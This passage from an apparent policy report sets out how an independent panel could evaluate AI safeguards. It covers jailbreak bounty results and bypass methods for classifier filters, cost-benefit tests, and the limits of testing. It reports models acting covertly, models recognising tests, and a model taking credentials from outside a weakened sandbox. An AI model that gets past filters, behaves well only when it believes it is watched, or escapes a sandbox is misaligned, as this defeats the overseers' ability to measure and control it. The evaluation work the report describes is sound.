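A sponsor that runs its own trial chooses the attacks, decides when to stop and grades the answers. Each choice can bias the result, even if the sponsor is honest. A panel should make as many of these choices as it can, starting with the attacks. It should include some attacks that the sponsor has never seen, since a filter may have learned to block the familiar ones. In the chemical weapons experiment, Sharma and colleagues did this themselves, using 5,681 attacks built from techniques they had left out of the filters' training examples.

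Grading is easy to neglect. In the bounty trial, outsiders did the attacking, but a language model graded the answers against a list of points that a harmful answer would contain. Testers found the grading easier to beat than the filters. Some obtained very long answers that earned points for their length, and others reworded a question until it was nearly harmless. The researchers believe that many of these high-scoring answers would have been of little use to an attacker. These errors made the filters look worse than they were, but a grader that missed disguised answers would make them look better. The panel's biologists should grade a sample of the answers themselves, without knowing whether the filters were on.

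The testers should also attack the product as customers use it. In the bounty trial, one participant's apparent universal jailbreak was due to a mistake Anthropic had made in connecting the filters to the model. The mistake let through up to 128 more tokens (roughly 100 words) after a filter was triggered. Testing the filter program alone would not have revealed this.

Independent testers get different results. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the answers they produced were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no protection. The institute also reports that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse found dozens of weaknesses, including new routes to a universal jailbreak. These testers are specialists with time and, often, help from the developer, so their success does not mean that a novice would succeed. But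 if the panel had seen only the bounty trial, it might have concluded that nobody could find a universal jailbreak.

### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three assumes that future attempts will resemble the ones in the test. That is reasonable for parachutes but not for attackers, who look for whatever the testers overlooked. The panel therefore needs testers who know how the filter works, learn from each failure and have a reason to keep trying. Sharma and colleagues told participants how the system was built and which of their answers had succeeded. They also admit a weakness in the incentives. Participants were paid as soon as an answer reached half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

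Anthropic's next study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), found two ways around the earlier filters. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless material, or they could have the model disguise its answer so that the output filter, which checked answers without the questions, did not detect it. The new design checks the question and answer together. The researchers then ran bounty trials on four systems. They counted a bypass as serious if it answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and as universal if it answered all eight.

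| System | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Serious bypasses per 1,000 attempts | Universal bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None |

The final version's rate is about a quarter of the original's, but it is based on a single bypass. At the original rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 bypasses on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The improvement is plausible because the new design fixes known weaknesses, but these counts are too small to establish its size. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and payments changed partway through. Because the rate is calculated per attempt, testers who send thousands of half-hearted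 requests lower it without making the filter any better.

Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A panel that relied on the bounty alone would have missed them.

Testing should go in rounds, in which the testers attack, the sponsor repairs what they find, and the testers attack again. The panel has to fix the number of rounds and the hours in each beforehand, because a sponsor who can go on repairing will eventually get a round in which the testers find nothing, if only because they are tired or out of ideas. The panel should also ask whether testing will continue after the last round. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes how the company moved participants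 straight from a finished programme to another on its new Claude Opus 4 model. Continued testing would give the panel early warning that a finding has gone out of date.

### Why layers do not multiply

Suppose that the company adds a second invented filter, which on its own lets 5 per cent of dangerous requests succeed. It is tempting to multiply this by the first filter's 2 per cent and announce a combined rate of 0.1 per cent, but the two may let through the same requests. The correct calculation is:

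share that passes both = share that passes the first × share of those that also passes the second

If every request that passes the first filter also passes the second, the combined rate is 2 per cent, or 20,000 successes in a million requests instead of 1,000.

In this example, 0.1 per cent would be wrong even if the two filters had nothing in common. Multiplying the two rates counts the chatbot's own refusals twice, because both rates include them. Of the 400 requests in 1,000 that the chatbot would answer, the first filter lets through 20, or 5 per cent, and the second lets through 50, or 12.5 per cent. If the filters fail independently on those 400, an average of 2.5 requests in 1,000 get past both, a combined rate of 0.25 per cent.

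The panel can measure how much the filters' failures overlap by sending the 20 requests that beat the first filter to the second. If 12 of them also beat the second, the combined rate is 1.2 per cent. With only 20 requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.6 per cent, so the testers should collect a few hundred requests that beat the first filter before anyone quotes a combined rate.

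Layers help most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared two filter programs with a "probe", a calculation on the protected model's internal activity that takes very little compute. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the two filters tended to agree with each other more than the better one agreed with the probe. Combining the better filter with the probe stopped more attacks than combining the two filters, even though the second filter takes far more compute than the probe. Two filters from the same maker, trained on the same examples, may protect only slightly better than one.

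The panel has to know how layers are connected before it can combine their failure rates, because multiplying the rates is meaningless for some arrangements. In a two-stage system, a quick first stage screens all the traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a slower second stage, which decides whether to block them. An attack succeeds if it gets past either stage. With failure rates of 2 and 5 per cent, such a system would let through between 5 and 7 per cent of attacks, which is worse than the better stage alone. Developers use the arrangement because it uses less computation, and they compensate by setting the first stage to flag exchanges very readily. In Anthropic's final version, the first stage passed on about 5.5 per cent of ordinary traffic, and the system refused only 0.05 per cent.

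### From success rate to residual risk

The commissioning body wants to know how much danger remains with the filter in place, which depends on more than the success rate. The panel can also test whether the answers that get through are good enough to use, but it will need intelligence reports or experts' estimates to judge the number of attackers.

A successful jailbreak may make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave a model hard but harmless science questions, and it got 74 per cent right, compared with 32 and 49 per cent when they asked the same questions through two jailbreaks. A novice following such answers would often go wrong without knowing it. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks reduced accuracy very little, however, so the panel has to check each serious jailbreak separately. The Institute warns that whether a model complies with a request may be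 a poor guide to risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

The number of steps an attacker must complete also matters. In a model that Sharma and colleagues call illustrative, an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. If ten steps all need a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The model assumes that the steps are independent, but an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak gets the answers to all ten, which is why the researchers worry about universal jailbreaks.

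Attackers can also switch to another service. Suppose a user will try a rival chatbot if the filter blocks a dangerous request. The rival has no filter and answers 40 per cent of such requests. If the two chatbots' refusals are unrelated, the user's chance of success is 41 per cent, compared with 64 per cent without the filter. A filter that is 95 per cent effective on its own service therefore reduces this user's chance of success by only 36 per cent.

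The UK AI Security Institute thinks protection is still worthwhile under these conditions because it gives governments time to prepare. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so less careful developers will eventually offer the same ability without protection. Strong measures on the leading systems delay that point. The panel should therefore attach a date to any estimate of residual risk.

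### Grading the evidence

A commissioning body needs to know how good the evidence is as well as what it shows. The panel could use a scale like this:

| Grade | Evidence that the measure works |
|---|---|
| 1 | The sponsor states a result but gives too little detail for anyone to check it |
| 2 | The sponsor publishes its method, the number and type of attacks, and the results |
| 3 | Outsiders attack and adapt, but the sponsor sets the rules and grades the answers; or an outside body runs a fixed set of attacks |
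| 4 | An outside body designs the attacks, adapts them and grades the answers |
| 5 | A second outside body, working separately, gets a similar result under adaptive attack on the version in use |

The scale applies only to evidence that a measure works. One jailbreak that others can repeat is enough to show that a measure fails, whoever found the jailbreak.

Anthropic's bounty trials would earn grade 3. The UK AI Security Institute's tests come closer to grade 4, but its report describes general trends without comparing named products, so a buyer cannot tell which company's filter took seven hours to beat. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues shows how little evidence of this quality exists. It calls filters on requests and answers very effective against misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks, and says training on examples of attacks helps but leaves models open to new ones. It grades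 most measures in words and gives few success rates. Its graph showing a falling success rate for prompt injection attacks uses figures that the developers reported. The November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues attributes much of the uncertainty about measures to a lack of shared metrics and evaluation methods.

Even well-graded evidence is easy to misread. These errors are common, and each makes a measure look better than it is:

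- Joining results from different versions. Sharma and colleagues' two best-known results are that nobody found a universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours and that the filters added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals. The version that withstood the 3,000 hours refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. The 0.38 figure belongs to a later version, which those testers never attacked.
- Extending a result from the best-defended subject to everything else. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the 40-fold increase as an improvement between model generations. It comes from two systems and from biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The Institute found other subjects much easier to attack, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak at all.
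- Assuming that a cleverer model is a safer one. In data from a public attack competition, the Institute found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, which means that differences in ability account for about a tenth of the differences in resistance).
- Tuning a measure on the attacks used to test it. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best balance between the probe and the filter on the same attacks they used to report the result. Equal weights did almost as well, so it probably made little difference here, but with more settings to adjust the gain could be mostly illusory.
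- Taking silence as success. If nobody has reported a misuse of the chatbot, the filter may be working, or nobody may have tried, or the successful attackers may have kept quiet.

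## Judging cost and availability

Even if the panel confirms that the hypothetical filter stops 95 per cent of dangerous answers, the filter may cost more than it is worth, or only two or three companies may be able to install it. The panel can measure most of the costs by running the filter, much as it measured effectiveness. Estimating what the protection is worth will be far harder, because that depends on the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

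### The cost account

The panel should list six kinds of cost separately, because different people pay them.

| Cost | Who bears it | What the panel can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | The company, then its customers through higher prices | Extra computing per answer on ordinary traffic |
| Delay | Users | Extra seconds before an answer begins and ends |
| Wrongly refused requests | Users, and the company if they leave | Refusals of harmless requests, subject by subject |
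| Staff | The company, and outside testers who work for little | Hours spent building, testing and repairing the measure |
| Later release | The company, and users who have to wait | Days between the planned and the actual release |
| Lost capability | Honest users who needed the ability | Scores on ordinary tasks with and without the measure |

Computing has the best published figures. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that their filters added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* put the overhead of the newest version at roughly 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues give the steps in between, with the earlier pair of filters set at 100:

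| Version | Relative computing cost | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of filters | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The single filter was more expensive because it used a larger program to read the answers. The two-stage version sent everything through a small filter, which cost about a third as much as the full one, and passed a tenth of the traffic on to the full filter. The total was 1/3 + 1/10, or 43 per cent of the cost of running the full filter on everything, and the small filter accounted for 77 per cent of that total. The final version replaced the small filter with a probe, which reuses calculations the chatbot makes anyway. For one open model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared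 with 8 billion for a small separate model. Some of the saving came from ordinary engineering, which made the updated full filter three times cheaper before the researchers put anything in front of it.

If a panel had reported in early 2025 that such filters add a quarter to computing costs, the figure would have been out of date within a year. Every cost estimate therefore needs a date, and it also needs to name the model. Anthropic's figure of 1 per cent applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4, a larger model than the one Sharma and colleagues protected. The same filter would add a bigger percentage to the cost of running a small, cheap chatbot.

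The fall in wrong refusals is harder to determine because it depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent of harmless queries. The earlier figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and those filters covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to a wider range of weapons, the filters refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic, and the fall from that rate would be 97 per cent. Measured from the 0.073 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues give for the earlier pair of filters, the fall is about a third. All three comparisons use published numbers, and the last is probably the fairest. It still needs care, because developers set the threshold that determines how readily a filter refuses.

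An average over all traffic is also a poor measure of how a filter affects the people whose requests it blocks most often. The hypothetical filter wrongly blocks one ordinary biology question in 200. If the service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100,000 are about biology, its sponsor can truthfully say that the filter wrongly refuses 0.005 per cent of requests. A biologist asking ordinary questions about the subject would be refused 0.5 per cent of the time, a hundred times that rate.

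*BioFirewall* (2026) reports a much worse case, in which models had to judge whether biological sequences were hazardous, a task that people defending against biological weapons need done. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to consider 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 per cent. Sonnet refused 83 per cent of the toxins and Opus 76 per cent, with overlapping margins of error, so Sonnet's extra refusals seem to have added little protection. Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused to consider a sequence, but it let every toxin through.

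Delay depends on the design. Sharma and colleagues built their answer filter to check the text as the model writes it, so users do not have to wait for a complete answer. Other measures slow people down on purpose. Bengio and colleagues describe developers who require users to approve an AI agent's plan before it acts. A fifth of a second on every answer is probably harmless, while an approval every two minutes could make an agent useless. The panel should therefore report typical and worst delays rather than a total, because millions of tiny delays can add up to a number of hours that makes them look serious.

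Staff costs are easy to underestimate. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 during their bounty trial for what they estimate was 4,720 hours of attacks. That is about $20 an hour, which is very cheap for specialists. The rate was low because the programme paid mostly for successful answers and most of the effort produced none, so much of the testers' work was unpaid. The company's own engineers probably cost far more. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues has 29 authors and credits 14 of them with work on infrastructure. The work also continues after release. Bengio and colleagues cite some evidence that getting around protective measures is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them.

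To judge the cost of delaying a model's release, the panel could borrow a rule from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* distinguishes lost production from postponed production. Oil left in the ground during repairs can be sold later, so the company can claim little more than interest on the postponed income. AI models lose value faster than oil. If rivals will overtake a model within six months, a month's delay could permanently cost its developer a sixth of the income. Some of that income would go to the rivals, though, so that part would not be a loss to society as a whole.

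Lost capability is harder to reverse than a wrong refusal. A company can switch the filter off for a vaccine laboratory it trusts, but this doesn't help if the company kept the relevant biology out of the model's training data, because the model lacks that knowledge.

### Weighing cost against expected harm

The simplest decision rule is to adopt a measure if it prevents more harm than it costs. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* applies cost-benefit analysis to government proposals that affect the risk of death and injury, and its foreword warns that the tools still need good judgment. For a rare catastrophe, the calculation is:

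expected harm avoided per year = cut in yearly probability × size of the harm

Suppose the filter costs $100 million a year and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The filter breaks even when the two sides are equal:

cut in yearly probability = $100 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0001

This is 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000 each year. A loss of £1 trillion is large but plausible. HSE's checklist valued a prevented death at about £1.34 million in 2003. At that rate, 750,000 deaths amount to about £1 trillion, excluding illness and economic damage.

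To go beyond break-even, the panel needs the yearly probability without the filter. Suppose the filter cuts this probability by 36 per cent, the figure worked out earlier for a user who can switch to an unprotected rival.

| Yearly probability without the filter | Expected harm avoided per year | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $360 million | 0.28 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $36 million | 2.8 |
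| 1 in 100,000 | $3.6 million | 28 |

The filter is well worth its cost in the first row and a waste of money in the last, and nobody knows which row is right. If the filter cut the probability by 95 per cent, the benefits would be 2.6 times as large, which is a small change compared with the hundredfold range in the first column. Even if the panel spent a year establishing effectiveness to within a few percentage points, its verdict would still depend on the figure in the first column, which it knows least well.

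Waiting for evidence will not help much. Ten years without a catastrophe would only rule out yearly probabilities above about 26 per cent, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Experts can offer estimates, but these may differ by more than the values in the table do.

The panel can still usefully report the break-even point without judging whether the filter meets it: "The filter is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by at least one in 10,000." A minister with access to intelligence reports can then decide whether that is plausible. A cheaper filter makes the decision easier. If a company spends $1 billion a year on computing, a filter with an overhead of 23.7 per cent must lower the yearly chance by about 0.024 percentage points to break even, while one with an overhead of 1 per cent must lower it by 0.001.

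One objection to the rule is that it treats a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 million. People who buy insurance typically pay more than their expected loss to avoid a large one. The rule also adds up costs and benefits that fall on different people. A company worth $50 billion cannot lose more than that, however much damage its chatbot helps to cause. For the company, the filter breaks even only if it cuts the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points, 20 times the figure for society. The company could therefore calculate correctly and still decline to install a filter that everyone else would want.

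### Gross disproportion

British safety law presumes that an employer should adopt a safety measure, and the employer must justify leaving it out. Employers have to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase the Court of Appeal explained in 1949 in a case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. According to the judgment, quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"), the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice in "money, time or trouble", and can refuse the measure only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". HSE notes that the court also held that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows.

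HSE's checklist turns this into a formula. An employer may leave a measure out if:

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The factor is 1 under the simple rule and higher under the safety test. The courts have never said how much higher, and HSE has no formula for choosing the factor. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to a public inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

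The checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Eliminating the risk is worth only £9,283 because an explosion is so unlikely. If that value is multiplied by a factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000.

A factor of 10 would also change the safety test's verdict on the filter. In the middle row of the table, where cost is 2.8 times the benefit, the simple rule rejects the filter but the safety test requires it. In the last row, where the ratio is 28, both reject it. The safety test therefore favours protection in some close cases, but it depends on the same unknown probability.

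HSE's advice on uncertainty makes the test even stricter. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, HSE is not convinced by costs that exceed the limit by less than that factor, unless the employer has already used the most cautious values. The probability of an AI catastrophe could easily be ten times the panel's best estimate. An opponent of the filter would then have to show that costs were 100 times the benefits. Few measures are that expensive, so a strict reading would require almost any measure that might help.

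Nuclear engineers have made a similar complaint. In the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a taskforce found that companies and regulators concentrate on reducing each local risk and often neglect cost, delay and national priorities. Ministers agreed in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). They pointed to a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. They also promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, aiming to finish by the end of 2026. The government is not a neutral judge, because it wants more reactors quickly, but the "grossly disproportionate" test does encourage caution, since nobody has defined it in 77 years.

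Two of HSE's other rules would matter for AI. An employer cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid established good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective. Once most chatbot companies use filters, the others could no longer cite cost as a reason not to. HSE also counts only the costs that the employer bears, not those that fall on the public, which would suit a panel less well. The 500 people whose biology questions the hypothetical filter wrongly refuses each day would count only if the company lost their business.

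The commissioning body should choose the factor, because that choice is a judgment about how much to pay for safety. The panel should report the ratio and show which factors would change the decision.

### Who could install it

A measure that looks affordable may still be unavailable. A panel first needs to establish whether the measure is mature, and running it on a real service is much better evidence of this than a good laboratory result. Anthropic tested its final filter on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month before reporting the filter's results. Methods for giving AI agents verifiable identities are less mature. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether these methods would be practical at scale.

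Another obstacle is that a company that wants the filter may have to buy it from a competitor. Sharma and colleagues published their method but left out some details to keep the system secure. They also made their training examples with a model that had no safety training. A small company is unlikely to have such a model, and its supplier would be unwise to lend it one. The company would also need people who can set the threshold, watch for new attacks and repair the filter, and few people can do this work.

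The version that needs the least computing is also the hardest to use elsewhere, because its probe requires access to a model's internal activity and each new model needs a new probe. A small company that rents its model from a large developer has no such access. Unless the developer runs the filter for it, the company would need something like the two-stage version without a probe, which takes about eight times as much computing as the final version. If the panel reported that the filter was available and added 1 per cent to computing, that would be true for the large developer but would mislead the small company.

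Installation times also vary widely. A filter might take months to install, and a measure built into chips much longer. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, still favours chip-based measures, including chips that can prove what they are running. He also cites research showing that only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the processors used for AI. A filter that needs its own processors would be a heavier burden in other countries.

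Users of an openly released model can leave out the filter and undo the safety training. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's paid service for customising models, so a closed model can have the same weakness if its developer lets customers retrain it. The developer can still keep a separate filter in place, however. Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. For some threats, the hypothetical filter may therefore provide only about a year of protection, and the panel should not count ten years of benefits.

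Some measures also rely on features that later models may lack. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning works only while the model reasons in words that people can follow. If developers find it cheaper to have models reason in some other form, the monitor will stop working, however well it performed in the panel's tests. The panel should name the feature on which a measure depends, ask developers whether they plan to keep it, and reopen the finding if those plans change.

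### "Available" and "state of the art"

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 requires large plants to base their pollution controls on the "best available techniques", and it defines availability by maturity, cost and access. An available technique must be "developed on a scale which allows implementation in the relevant industrial sector", under conditions that are "economically and technically viable", taking account of costs and advantages. It can come from another country, as long as it is "reasonably accessible to the operator". The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* also covers best available techniques for nuclear operators, alongside the safety test.

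Technical working groups decide what qualifies, one industry at a time. Their members come from national governments, industry, environmental organisations and the European Commission, and a Commission office in Seville organises the work. Each group agrees which processes and pollutants to cover, then collects data on emissions, costs and operating conditions from working plants. The Seville office drafts conclusions from these data, and the group comments on them and negotiates the final version. Members who disagree can have their view recorded if they support it with evidence. National governments then vote, and the Commission publishes the conclusions as binding decisions. Promising techniques not yet in commercial use go on a separate list of emerging techniques.

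The method makes it hard for an industry to claim that something is impossible when a plant in the next country already does it. The directive also allows a regulator to set a looser limit for a plant if local conditions would make the cost disproportionate to the environmental benefit. That exception would have suited Canada's strawberry nursery. The drawback is that the process is slow. Plants have up to four years to comply with new conclusions, and the Commission aims to review each set within eight years, whereas the computation needed to run Anthropic's filters fell by more than 95 per cent in about a year.

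The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) uses a different standard. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework for managing serious risks and to model evaluations that are at least state of the art. The code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. Protective measures must be "appropriate", including resistant enough to attack, given how the company releases the model. Bengio and colleagues said it was too early to judge several new frameworks, including the code.

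A measure at the forefront of research may exist in only one laboratory. The hypothetical training method could be state of the art tomorrow and still count only as an emerging technique under the factory rules. The code's wording suits rich developers that can afford to lead, and it gives them a reason to keep improving. The factory definition is better for a rule that every company must follow. The code also appears to have no equivalent of the Seville working groups to decide which measures qualify. A standing panel could decide this if it met every few months and collected data from services already in use. It could publish one list of measures that any large service can install now and another of measures that only the leading developers can attempt.

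### Why both sides misstate costs

A company that will have to pay for a measure gains by exaggerating its cost, while a company that sells the measure gains by leaving some of the cost out. The same developer may do either, depending on whether it is addressing a regulator or a customer. Parson writes in Issues in Science and Technology that defenders of current practice usually argue that change would be expensive, difficult or futile, or would do as much harm as it prevented. The 1979 estimates relied heavily on companies that had reason to take that view.

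Honest estimates can also be wrong. Opponents usually price the measure as it exists today, while enthusiasts count the equipment and forget the disruption. Parson notes that engineering studies keep finding profitable ways to save energy that companies do not adopt, presumably because the studies miss some costs or other obstacles. He also points out that in a concentrated industry, the first company to adopt an expensive measure may lose customers to the others, but the cost can be small if they all adopt it together. A company may therefore accurately estimate what it would lose by acting alone when the relevant figure is its cost if the whole industry adopts the measure.

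In this example, which uses invented figures, a chatbot company says that a legal requirement to install the filter would cost it $100 million a year. The panel could ask about each line of the estimate, using HSE's rules where they fit.

| Cost | Claimed | What the panel finds | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $48 million | The company assumed a 24 per cent overhead, but the current filter adds 1 per cent | $2 million |
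| Sales lost during installation | $30 million | The company can install the filter when it launches its next model | $3 million |
| Staff | $12 million | Half of them already maintain other filters | $6 million |
| Customers who leave | $10 million | Few will leave if every service must have the filter | $1 million |
| Total | $100 million | | $12 million |

The company also left out the biology questions that the filter wrongly refuses, which number 500 a day, or 182,500 a year. If each refusal costs the user $20 in time and trouble, that adds about $4 million a year and brings the total to $16 million. The filter then breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability of the catastrophe by 0.0016 percentage points, instead of 0.01. A firm selling the filter might have quoted only the $2 million for computing, which would understate the total by about as large a factor as the company overstated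 it.

The panel should check cost claims as well as ask questions. It can run the filter on a sample of ordinary traffic and measure the computing and delay. Members from rival companies can say whether a staffing figure is plausible. Where the parties still disagree, the panel can publish a range and say which assumptions produce it. Even established regulators have trouble judging costs. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation*, a report on Britain's nuclear regulator, lists among its suggested steps better knowledge of the costs that the regulator's decisions impose.

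A year later, the panel should also compare the actual cost with each side's forecast and publish the figures. A company that exaggerated fivefold will have more trouble getting people to believe its next estimate. The best way to check claims about availability is a trial installation. If the sponsor says any competent team can set up the filter in six weeks, the panel can give the instructions to a small chatbot company and see how long it takes.

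## Recognising measures that cannot be tested directly

The panel cannot directly test the claim that the hypothetical training method will stop a far more capable future model from deceiving its overseers. Before it accepts a substitute for a direct test, it should find out exactly what prevents one, because a sponsor may also call a claim untestable to avoid paying for a test or showing anyone the results.

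There are six common obstacles, and a measure may face several at once.

| Obstacle | Sign that it applies |
|---|---|
| The target system does not exist yet | The claim covers models that nobody can hand over today |
| The model can recognise a test | Its behaviour changes when testers make the test more or less obvious |
| The failure is too rare to observe | The highest acceptable failure rate is below 3 divided by the number of trials the panel can run |
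| Nobody could undo the failure | The sponsor has no plan for putting things right after the first one |
| The test would itself be dangerous | A failure during the trial would harm people who have no part in it |
| Somebody is withholding the evidence | The results or records exist, but the panel cannot see them |

### What money and cooperation could fix

To tell whether a measure cannot be tested directly or the panel only lacks funds or access, the panel can ask what it would do with unlimited money and everyone's cooperation. If it would run an ordinary trial, the measure is testable, and the panel should report what it lacks.

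Secrecy is the clearest reason a measure cannot be tested directly. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms on which Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is placing six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may list the questions it could not assess and explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A panel should insist on the same right, so that readers can tell whether a question went unanswered because nobody could answer it or because the company withheld the answer.

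Sometimes the target system exists but the testers get a different one. According to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model. Testing the released version would solve that problem. But a claim about a model that nobody has built cannot be tested directly until the model exists.

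Rare failures are harder to classify. A model that handles ten million tasks a day and deceives somebody in one task per million will deceive people about ten times a day, but a trial of 3,000 tasks would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of catching a deception. To support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a million, the rule of three requires three million trials without a failure. At ten cents each, these would cost $300,000, which is expensive but possible. At $100 for each long task, they would cost $300 million, which makes the claim untestable in practice. If the failure occurs only in circumstances that nobody thought to include, such as a war or a bank run, more trials of the same kind will not reveal it.

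Some measures, such as the protection of model weights, can fail in ways that nobody can undo. A company can repair its filter after a jailbreak, but it cannot get back stolen copies of its weights. The panel therefore cannot wait for real thefts and learn from them, as it can with jailbreaks, but it can pay specialists to try to steal worthless weights from an identical system.

### What test recognition does to the numbers

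Suppose the sponsor of the training method reports 3,000 trials in which the model deceived nobody. The upper bound on its rate of deception is then about 0.1 per cent. But suppose also that the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90 per cent of the trials. Only the other 300 are informative about its behaviour when it believes a situation is real, so the upper bound rises to 3/300, or 1 per cent. With n trials and no failures, if the model recognises a share r of them:

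upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (n × (1 − r))

| Share of trials recognised | Informative trials out of 3,000 | Upper bound | Trials needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% | 6,000 |
| 90% | 300 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 99% | 30 | About 10% | 300,000 |
| All | 0 | No bound | No number is enough |

When a model recognises some trials as tests, the panel has to run more trials to learn how the model behaves outside testing. If the model recognises every trial, the results contain no information about that behaviour, however many trials the panel runs.

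The formula is hard to apply. The panel has to estimate r, and it mostly learns about recognition when the model mentions it, so the true share may be higher. The unrecognised trials also have to resemble the rest. If the trials the model fails to recognise are mainly dull ones that give it little reason to deceive anybody, even the 300 are less informative than their number suggests.

### How often models recognise tests

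The real study closest to the invented training method dates from September 2025. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Across a range of tests, covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. By the formula used for the filter, the method was about 97 per cent effective on both. However, OpenAI warned that rare but serious failures remained, and that the models had become better at recognising tests, which might have distorted the results.

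The distortion could in theory account for the whole improvement. If the trained o3 still acted covertly in 13 per cent of situations it took to be real, but recognised 97 per cent of the tests and never acted covertly in those, its measured rate of covert action would also be 0.4 per cent. This is probably much too pessimistic, but the two rates alone cannot rule it out. OpenAI reported in a March 2026 follow-up that its models had reasoned more about grading and oversight as it trained them for greater capability.

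The newest models seem to recognise tests more often than earlier ones. Anthropic published a system card, a developer's account of its own tests, with Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the card's main figures. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits for cases in which the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. It found such cases in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. cheema complains that the card contains little or no estimate of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A panel would need that estimate, and Anthropic is in the best position to produce it.

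Another set of results suggests that recognition only partly explains how models behave in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same recognition scores, so recognition is unlikely to explain most of the gap between them. The recognition scores come from different tests, though, so the comparison is rough.

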